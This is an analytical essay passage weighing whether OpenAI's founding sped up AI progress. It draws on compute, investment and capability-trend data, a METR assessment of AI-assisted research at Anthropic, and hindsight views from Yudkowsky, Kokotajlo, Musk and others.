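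## What the measured pace of AI shows, 2010 to 2026

If OpenAI made AI advance faster, the change might appear in data on how much compute developers use, how well models do on tests, and how much money and how many chips go into the field. Different versions of the claim that OpenAI accelerated AI imply that the pace changed at different dates.

If the founding alone sped up the race, by starting a contest for staff and alarming DeepMind, progress should be faster from about 2016. If OpenAI mattered mainly because it showed that scaling works, the change should come around 2020 and be clearest in language models. If ChatGPT made the difference, spending should jump in 2023 and capabilities somewhat later, since a very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If OpenAI only moved researchers around, the pace should not change. If the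 argument about spare compute is right, there should be a sudden jump, then slower growth until the field is back on its old path.

### Training compute

Two studies cover the years around OpenAI's founding. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, examines the largest training runs since 2012. The compute used in these runs grew about 300,000-fold in five years, from the image-recognition network by Hinton and his students to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, covers more than a hundred notable systems going back to the 1950s. Several of the researchers later started Epoch AI, a research group that now tracks the leading language models.

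| Systems counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable systems (*Three Eras*) | before 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |
| Notable systems (*Three Eras*) | 2010 to 2022 | about 6 months | 4-fold |
| Very large systems (*Three Eras*) | late 2015 to 2022 | about 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Largest runs (*AI and Compute*) | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Leading language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

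The rates differ partly because Amodei and Hernandez followed only the record-holders, which grew faster than the field as a whole. In both studies, the fast growth began when researchers took up deep learning, years before December 2015.

Sevilla and colleagues found that in late 2015, close to OpenAI's founding, companies began to train a few systems with ten to a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones. OpenAI did not start this shift, because the first of these systems was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion two months before OpenAI was founded. The training compute of these very large systems then grew more slowly than that of the rest of the field. If fear of OpenAI made Google and DeepMind hurry from 2016, it did not make their training runs grow faster.

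The evidence for a break around 2020 is mixed. Fivefold growth a year is more than twice the rate for very large systems in *Three Eras*, which fits the idea that GPT-3 changed what companies were willing to spend. But the two figures cover different models, and their periods overlap by two years. GPT-3 also stands out less when compared with non-language systems. By OpenAI's own estimates, AlphaGo Zero had used roughly half as much compute in 2017, so GPT-3 changed what companies used large amounts of compute for more than it changed how much they used.

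### Money and chips after ChatGPT

The clearest break comes in 2023. In Epoch AI's estimates, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If it would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 too, it ended the year 2.4 times as high as it would have been. At the slower rate, reaching that level would have taken about eleven more months, which gives a rough estimate of how far the boom brought forward the supply of chips.

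ChatGPT was not the only cause of the surge. Nvidia had announced the H100, the chip that led it, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. But Stanford University's AI Index reports show that private investment in AI fell by about a quarter in 2022, after a decade of growth. In 2023 the total fell slightly again, while investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold to about $25 billion. It is hard to think of anything other than ChatGPT that would have moved so much money so quickly. Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI has since approached $1 trillion a year.

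However, the extra chips did not make the largest training runs grow faster. Training compute for the leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI fits the same rate to the whole period. Epoch AI also notes that organizations other than the leading laboratories use much of the world's AI compute. Much of the new supply probably went into running models for customers.

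The combined revenue of several AI companies can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth rate rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold, and neither had changed its pace. The total's growth sped up because Anthropic made up a larger share of it over time.

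### Test scores

AI capabilities can improve without more compute, so testing the acceleration claim also requires a measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. On its arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that.

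Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

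OpenAI may have had a large part in the 2024 break, though no version of the claim predicts a break that year. It released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and built ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index up to June 2026. On Epoch AI's scores, the Chinese company DeepSeek passed o1-mini four months after its release, and Google passed the full version of o1 after three and a half months. Both companies had OpenAI's example to follow, as competitors did after GPT-3.

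Still, the break in the index came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models probably don't fully explain it. Around that time, companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

The index can't be used to test whether the pace of progress changed in 2016 or 2020, because its oldest models date from December 2021. Even an effect of ChatGPT would be hard to detect. In Epoch AI's table, the uncertainty range for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model from early 2022, runs from 104 to 122 points, a spread of 18 points that equals more than two years of progress at the rate of the time.

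METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has a measure of their progress that starts in 2019. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how likely a model is to complete a task of a given length. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Horizons have doubled about every seven months over the whole period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that steady exponential growth fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

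So METR's measure has no obvious break at GPT-3 or ChatGPT. But the early models on the line are GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all built by OpenAI. They show how fast OpenAI improved, but not how fast anyone else would have improved without it.

Epoch AI finds that the growth of time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Several people have checked whether flaws in the measure could produce such a result. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Steadily improving models would therefore seem to leap ahead in that range and then slow down. Models passed through it in about 2023 and 2024, but their horizons grew faster afterwards, so this flaw does not explain the speed-up.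 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks used to test them. METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

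### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR also studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined the scores of unreleased models on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the same scores produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

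METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

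Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". In 2018, Karpathy worried that OpenAI's publications could do the same. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped test the theories of racing.

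The scores that METR could publish fit more than one pattern. Scores from the public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

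If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow because of better algorithms and more training compute, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total (3 × ½ + ½ = 2). If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

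Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore estimates that about ten times the labour is needed, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times.

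OpenAI's influence is harder to find in recent data because AI itself now speeds up progress. But an earlier head start does not disappear. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once it reaches a certain level, and OpenAI brought that level forward by a year. Every later advance then also comes a year sooner. At any given date, AI will be further ahead by two years' worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's effect will therefore look twice as large, but the time gained is still one year.

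### Turning spending into time

To see how much time a large training run gains, one can ask how long the field would have taken to reach the same size. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a run ten times larger than the trend arrives early by

log 10 / log g

years. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that is 1.53 years. Epoch AI's latest figure is fivefold, which gives 1.43 years, or about seventeen months. A 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth, from Epoch AI, puts the answer between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

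GPT-3 used about 9.5 times as much compute as Google's T5, which had come out seven months before. Other models were growing too, so GPT-3 was less than ten times above the trend. If compute had grown fivefold a year from T5, the field would have matched GPT-3 in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3 came out. At the same rate from Meena, which used a third of GPT-3's compute, the field would have matched it in September 2020, four months after it came out. These delays are close to the lower end of the six months to two years suggested by the history of Google's and DeepMind's models.

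The calculation probably understates OpenAI's effect, though, because it assumes fivefold annual growth. That rate comes from a world in which GPT-3 succeeded, and its success may have led other companies to spend more. The formula should use the growth rate in a world without OpenAI. If that rate were only threefold a year, a run ten times above the trend would have come 2.1 years early.

Training compute has grown mostly because developers spend more on it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, while better and cheaper chips add a factor of about 1.4. If training budgets had stayed at their 2020 level, a tenfold increase in compute would have taken more than six years. Budgets would very likely have risen without OpenAI, since Google was already building larger models, but the rate depended on developers deciding each year to spend several times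 as much as the year before.

### What a straight line can hide

A smooth trend does not refute the claim that OpenAI sped up the race. Training compute grows exponentially only as long as companies keep raising their budgets. If GPT-3 and ChatGPT led them to do so, growth would have slowed without OpenAI. But the trend would look the same if Google had been ready to spend the money anyway.

A break in the trend does not prove the claim either. The jump in late 2015 came from DeepMind, Nvidia's new chip contributed to the surge of 2023, and AI-assisted research probably explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI may have helped bring about some of these causes. Its success gave Nvidia more customers, for example, and its former employees founded Anthropic. Estimating OpenAI's share requires judging what those companies and people would have done without it, and growth rates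 do not measure that.

Many plausible effects would also be too small to see. Suppose OpenAI had added 5% to the world's AI researchers for five years, without adding any compute. In Cotra's simple model, algorithms would then have improved about 2.5% faster, and the field would have ended up roughly six weeks ahead, a difference none of these measures could detect. OpenAI's few dozen early researchers may have had an even smaller effect.

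Even if OpenAI's founding sped up AI progress by a year, the effect could be hard to detect. A year of progress corresponds to a fivefold increase in training compute, but models from the same period can differ by more than that. Google described LaMDA and PaLM in papers three months apart in 2022, and PaLM used seven times as much training compute.

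## What participants and critics say in hindsight, 2021 to 2026

Several founders and critics have since said what effect they think the founding of OpenAI had. Each compares what happened with what they imagine would have happened without OpenAI, which they seldom describe in detail. Nobody can tell from growth rates what Sutskever would have done if he had stayed at Google, or whether Hassabis would have used a longer lead to slow down.

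In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether OpenAI's work might be raising the risk of human extinction. A former MIRI employee replied that it wasn't obvious what to compare OpenAI with. Using MIRI as an example, the employee described scenarios in which everyone who works there vanishes, the organisation collapses and its staff find other jobs, another group takes it over, or it carries on with a different purpose. The questioner chose a world in which OpenAI did not exist but its staff did. This is sensible, because Sutskever and Schulman were already good researchers before OpenAI hired them, but one still has to decide where they would have worked and who would have paid for their experiments.

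The same commenter pointed out that indirect effects can reverse the judgment of whether founding a lab was good. If OpenAI one day builds a safe AGI and DeepMind would have failed to, founding DeepMind would have been good for humanity even if DeepMind's own work only made things worse, because OpenAI would not exist without DeepMind.

Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote in 2021 that former insiders with a negative impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say publicly and had conflicts of interest, and that this applied to him. The public verdicts therefore come mostly from outsiders or from people in a dispute with OpenAI.

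### Yudkowsky and the lost cooperation

Yudkowsky has been the harshest critic. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of his posts, covers his two reasons. One is that the launch destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI. The other is that OpenAI encouraged people to think AI should be open to everyone, which would be fatal if nobody knew how to control it.

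One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky was not entirely serious, but he said much the same four years later. Big Think quotes him telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that on the day OpenAI launched, he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". MIRI, which he had founded, publicly welcomed OpenAI on the day of its launch.

Even if AGI would have arrived in the same year without OpenAI, Yudkowsky could still think that the founding made it deadlier, because more people would be hurrying to build it and more of them would have the means.

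Others in the discussion asked what exactly had been lost. A commenter who largely agreed with Yudkowsky answered that there were now two leading AGI laboratories instead of one, that researchers were under more pressure to publish, and that everyone knew about the scaling laws. But the commenter conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway. The commenter objected to having a second competitor, and said it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. Another commenter doubted that anyone would have cooperated in the six years after 2015 even without OpenAI.

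The doubter has the stronger argument, at least for 2015. The known cooperation consisted of some friendly conferences and an ethics board that met once. It might have grown into something useful, but Yudkowsky's claim holds only if there was a good chance of that, and he hasn't explained why there was. His complaint about openness also overstates what OpenAI did. Google was publishing far more research, and by 2019 OpenAI was withholding some of its models. He may still be right that the founding increased the risk, but "trashed" implies that humanity's chances were much better before it.

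### Kokotajlo and the plan that failed

According to Windows Central, Kokotajlo says that Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and use the lead for safety, and that the plan collapsed when Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they feared an AGI "dictator". Kokotajlo was not at DeepMind in 2015, so he knows of the plan second-hand. The founders' 2017 emails show that he is right about their motive.

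His own proposal is quite different from DeepMind's old plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the agreement he would like the United States and China to reach. They would forbid very rapid progress by AI systems that do AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. Developers would publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced models. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no project could gain an overwhelming lead.

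This resembles Altman's hope in 2015 that many AIs would keep each other in check. Kokotajlo can still regret the founding of OpenAI without contradicting himself, because without a treaty a single leader can at least slow down without being overtaken, and with a treaty that everyone can verify, all the developers can slow down together. But he evidently thinks that one project with a huge lead is dangerous too, and that concern was the founders' main reason for starting OpenAI.

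### Did the warnings create the laboratories?

According to DT Next's *Doomsdai*, Altman said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky had also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor, so he had some part in the origin of both laboratories.

Altman may have been teasing a critic, but others have said much the same. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that worrying about AI risk had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and had sped up AI. Berger thought that donors trying to reduce the risk had not faced this possibility squarely enough, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

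If warnings about AGI helped inspire OpenAI, they could have inspired someone else in 2016 or 2017. Many rich people in technology had heard the same warnings as Musk and Altman, so OpenAI was less of an accident than it seems in accounts that begin with Larry Page's insult at a party. But people who hear that AGI is extremely dangerous do not have to respond by building it. Reid Hoffman, for example, backed OpenAI but also pledged money to help DeepMind separate from Google.

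### Musk in court

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit he had funded. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes his view that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, exists to make a profit.

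William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. If nobody had, Musk is the only source for the story that he tried to get the government involved before he turned to Altman.

Musk's fear of DeepMind, at least, predated the trial. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes Hassabis as a huge theme of the emails and texts in the case. But some of Musk's reasons were flimsy. Mallaby writes that Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a video game called *Evil Genius*. A LessWrong commenter found the emails strange because Hassabis seemed to have ordinary humane values, so a clear lead for him should have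 been about the best outcome anyone could hope for, short of being in charge themselves. Another replied that this would follow only if someone was bound to end up in sole control, which Musk and Altman did not believe.

Under cross-examination on 30 April, Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was pressed on whether xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. He said that AI companies generally did this, and then answered "Partly." OpenAI's models had therefore probably saved xAI time. Distillation costs less than training a model from scratch, and a company can do it without reading its rival's papers, so closing its research did not stop OpenAI from helping its competitors.

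The trial did not settle whether the founding was a mistake. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said existential risk was outside the scope of the case when Musk's lawyer asked what Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, could discuss as a witness. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. In July, The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported that he intended to appeal.

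### "All roads lead to acceleration"

Two months after the verdict, Musk told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that he had not meant to accelerate AI but "my actions have really accelerated AI" (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He recalled creating OpenAI as "essentially a counterweight to Google", which at the time had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Anthropic, he said, had then come out of OpenAI and was now the leader.

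Musk has conceded the critics' main factual claim more plainly than any other founder. Altman and Brockman were still arguing in November 2026 that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But Musk had left OpenAI's board by the time it built GPT-3 and took Microsoft's money, and he has no special knowledge of what Google would have done otherwise. If true, his admission would also make him one of the most important people in the history of AI. He did not estimate how much time was lost, and his only example was Anthropic.

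Musk also said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so one could be sad about it or join the club. This is in tension with his admission, because if every road led to the same speed, his own choice made no difference. He may have meant only that people who try to restrain AI by building more of it end up speeding it up, which is close to what Ben Hoffman wrote in 2017. Either way, the belief is convenient for the owner of xAI. Musk said too that he had decided to look on the bright side of AI, a choice that The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says "conveniently serves his own interests".

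### DeepMind keeps its lead

Kokotajlo's verdict depends on a scenario in which DeepMind stays ahead and slows down before AI becomes dangerous. Hoffman imagined something similar in 2017. At least four things must go right: DeepMind has to keep its lead, Hassabis has to recognise that AGI is near, Google has to let him slow down, and his researchers have to make good use of the time. If each step had a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four would succeed 24% of the time.

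A plan with a one in four chance of working can still be very valuable. If the risk of disaster is 10% when the plan works and 50% when it doesn't, the plan reduces the overall risk from 50% to about 40%. Kokotajlo therefore doesn't have to show that DeepMind would probably have succeeded. However, these figures leave out the chance that Google would have ended up with permanent control, which he has to count.

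The first step looks doubtful because DeepMind's leaders underestimated language models. Without OpenAI, the lead might have passed to Google Brain, where Shazeer was urging the company to replace its search engine with a chatbot. Google put Hassabis in charge of both laboratories only in 2023, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so without OpenAI he might not have been running the laboratory that got closest to AGI.

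Google's willingness to let Hassabis slow down is harder to judge. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who seems to have been less interested in AI's long-term potential than Page and Brin were. If so, Pichai would have seen little point in pausing for the sake of AGI, but he would also have had less reason to rush towards it. The best evidence for this alternative is that Google kept its chatbots private for years when no competitor threatened its business, although a laboratory can withhold a product while building more powerful ones.

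Hassabis probably would have behaved differently with fewer competitors. In June 2026 he spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" and worried about a race to the bottom, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. But it is easy for him to blame the competition now, and no one can check how cautious he would have been without it.

A company leading alone would also have had no equally capable critics. Musk told The Economist that leading laboratories should have a week or two to test each other's new models before release, because officials often don't know what to look for. He said Amazon, not the government, noticed how dangerous Anthropic's Mythos model could be for computer security and called the White House. With only one careful company in the lead, a similar danger might have gone unnoticed for longer, or the company might have noticed it and told nobody.

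### Someone else founds the second laboratory

People who defend the founding often assume that another group would soon have done the same. Altman expressed a similar view in 2015 when he said AGI was going to happen anyway, and Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. He told Mounk that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, which made it "a competitive safety thing", and that Anthropic's founders later wanted to be safer than OpenAI. If people who distrust the leading laboratory tend to start their own, someone else would probably have challenged DeepMind had OpenAI not existed.

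Other people certainly wanted to build AGI. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, and Altman proposed an AGI laboratory to him without being asked. But Mallaby's pattern is based on very few cases, and Anthropic isn't independent evidence, because its founders came from OpenAI.

Two less successful companies show that wanting to build AGI was not enough. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted in 2021 that Vicarious and Numenta were explicitly trying to build AGI and did no safety research. Neither became a serious competitor to DeepMind. OpenAI had Sutskever, famous backers and, eventually, leaders willing to bet almost everything on large experiments. Another company in its place would have needed similar advantages to have the same effect.

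The claim that a race was inevitable also leaves open when it would have started. Suppose that, without OpenAI, there was a 20% chance each year that someone would found a laboratory equally good at attracting money and talent. There would be about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) that nobody had done so after five years, and the average wait would be five years. A race would be almost certain in the long run, but OpenAI would have brought its start forward by several years. To show that the founding made little difference, its defenders need to show that a similar laboratory would soon have been founded anyway.

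If OpenAI had not been founded, the lab that took its place might also have been worse. One LessWrong commenter who had followed the field for a decade had expected AGI to come from finance, or from large companies with no interest in its dangers. The commenter thought it was a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI were ahead instead, and credited Yudkowsky. If Musk had founded the other lab alone, he would have had the control that Sutskever and Brockman refused him in 2017.

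*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) calls OpenAI a "net-positive influence", mainly because it released products that were useful but obviously fallible, which gave the public something concrete to argue about. If a more secretive laboratory had taken OpenAI's place, it might have added to the competition without releasing products so early, leaving the public without this warning.

### The researchers stay at Google

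This version is closest to what the questioner in the 2020 LessWrong discussion had in mind, and both sides can use it. Defenders think Sutskever and his colleagues would have made the same discoveries at Google, so founding OpenAI didn't speed up the race. Critics think Google would have done less with those discoveries.

The defenders' argument depends on Google paying for something like GPT-3 at about the same time. Google had the chips and the transformer, and some of its researchers believed in large language models. But a researcher's surroundings matter. Mallaby writes that Sutskever loved OpenAI partly because it revered engineers, whereas many academics looked down on engineering. At Google he would have had more computers, but he would have had to persuade sceptical colleagues before using thousands of them for one experiment. If OpenAI brought large language models forward by about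 a year, as their history suggests, the defenders are slightly wrong about the timing.

The effect on competition would have been larger. Hinton, Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei might all have worked for the same company, and Microsoft would have had no obvious partner to help it compete with Google in search. Chatbots would probably have reached the public later. People who worry mainly about a race would have welcomed this outcome, but it was exactly the monopoly the founders feared. It is hard to object to both the race and the monopoly in this case, because which one occurred depended on where the same few researchers were hired.

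The former MIRI employee thought in 2020 that a larger share of technical staff worked on risk at OpenAI than at DeepMind, and suggested that many researchers pick up opinions about how AI should be used from the people they have lunch with. If so, OpenAI may have made some of them more careful than they would have become at Google. Refusing to hire a researcher who cares only about capabilities might not slow AI down, because that person could get as much computing power elsewhere.

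This benefit was probably small. Within about a year, Amodei, Christiano and several other leading safety researchers had left OpenAI. A commenter in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* thought that OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have got jobs at DeepMind instead, where they could have had the same conversations.

### OpenAI stays small and closed

Some people object less to the founding than to what OpenAI did with Microsoft's money. Their objection assumes that OpenAI could have existed without training GPT-3 or selling a chatbot, and kept its most useful discoveries to itself. It would have had to keep good researchers without the pay and computers that others offered, and find donors willing to support it for many years. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was already losing people over pay, and Musk thought it had no chance of mattering without far more money.

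A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten made this objection more bluntly during a later argument over OpenAI's for-profit company. The reader thought that without a commercial OpenAI, all its employees would quit and join "ClosedAI down the street", leaving the charity with no money or influence. Someone replied that this underestimated the value of OpenAI's technology and customers and the difficulty of moving a whole company at once. The reply is fair for the 2020s, but in 2019 OpenAI had much less to keep its staff from leaving. Even in November 2023, when it had a great deal, nearly all its employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft after the board dismissed him.

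Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started in 2024, shows that a laboratory can attract investors without selling anything. But by then he was one of the best-known AI researchers, and his investors had seen ChatGPT make other companies rich. OpenAI had neither advantage when it was looking for money in 2018.

Critics disagree about whether OpenAI should have been closed. Yudkowsky thinks it was too ready to share AI with everyone. Musk complained to The Economist that a nonprofit "meant to be an open source AI company" now kept its technology to itself. He would have objected to a closed nonprofit nearly as much as to a closed business.

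One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* defended openness as a way to calm a race. The commenter argued that a laboratory can spend time on safety if it knows how far its rivals have got and expects them to publish, because it will never be more than a few months behind. The commenter compared this to inspections under the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, and said laboratories should start early because trust between rivals takes time to build. The reply was that publishing lets in many new competitors, and that a laboratory can share something with DeepMind without sharing it with the world.

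Private sharing seems the better option, because it would have given the leading laboratories the same information about each other without helping anyone new to catch up. But OpenAI would have had to trust Hassabis, and its founders had started it because they didn't trust him. A small, closed OpenAI would most likely have done little harm but also had little influence. Google would have had little need to speed up in response, and the founders would not have had the counterweight they wanted.

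### Would China have raced anyway?

Mallaby's book describes the rivalry between the United States and China as making the race among American companies almost impossible to stop, though it isn't clear whether this is Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's. If it is right, none of the alternatives would have given anyone much time, and DeepMind might have had to hurry even with no rivals in the West.

A LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book was not convinced. The reviewer pointed out that countries have agreed on treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. The reviewer also noted that much of Mallaby's own evidence suggested Altman and Musk had started a race for reasons unrelated to China, and suspected that people mention China mainly to excuse a competition they want anyway.

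The reviewer is right about the founders' motives. Altman did not mention China in his May 2015 proposal or in his fuller plan a month later, and Musk began using it as an argument only in 2017. But what China would have done without OpenAI is a separate question. Its government announced its plan to lead the world in AI more than a year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind would have built AlphaGo without OpenAI, so China would probably have made the plan anyway.

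Competition from China would have limited how long DeepMind could wait only if Chinese laboratories had been close behind. If they had been five years behind, a lone Western leader could have spent several years on safety before they caught up. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was getting quite close to Anthropic's Fable, and that China had a good chance of leading eventually because it has so much more electricity. That is weak evidence of how close China would have been without OpenAI, because Moonshot started after ChatGPT and Chinese researchers had years of published work on large language models to learn from. The small gap that some people now cite to defend OpenAI's founding may be a result of it.

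People can take the Chinese threat seriously without concluding that everyone should race. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, describes his forecast *AI 2027* as a path to superintelligence "dangerously accelerated by US-China race dynamics". Kokotajlo has since proposed an agreement with China for that reason. To discourage cheating, each side might hold a switch that could disable the other's new computers if the deal broke down.

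In 2021 a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts doubted that countries could agree on AI, because it was cheap to develop, gave a huge strategic advantage and advanced so fast. The last two points are even truer in 2026, but the most advanced models are no longer cheap to develop. Companies now train them in enormous data centres, which inspectors can find much more easily than a few hundred chips in an office. If DeepMind had been the only leading company, an American or British government would have had only one company to inspect, but China's government would have had to trust an agreement that left DeepMind's owner, Google, alone in the lead.
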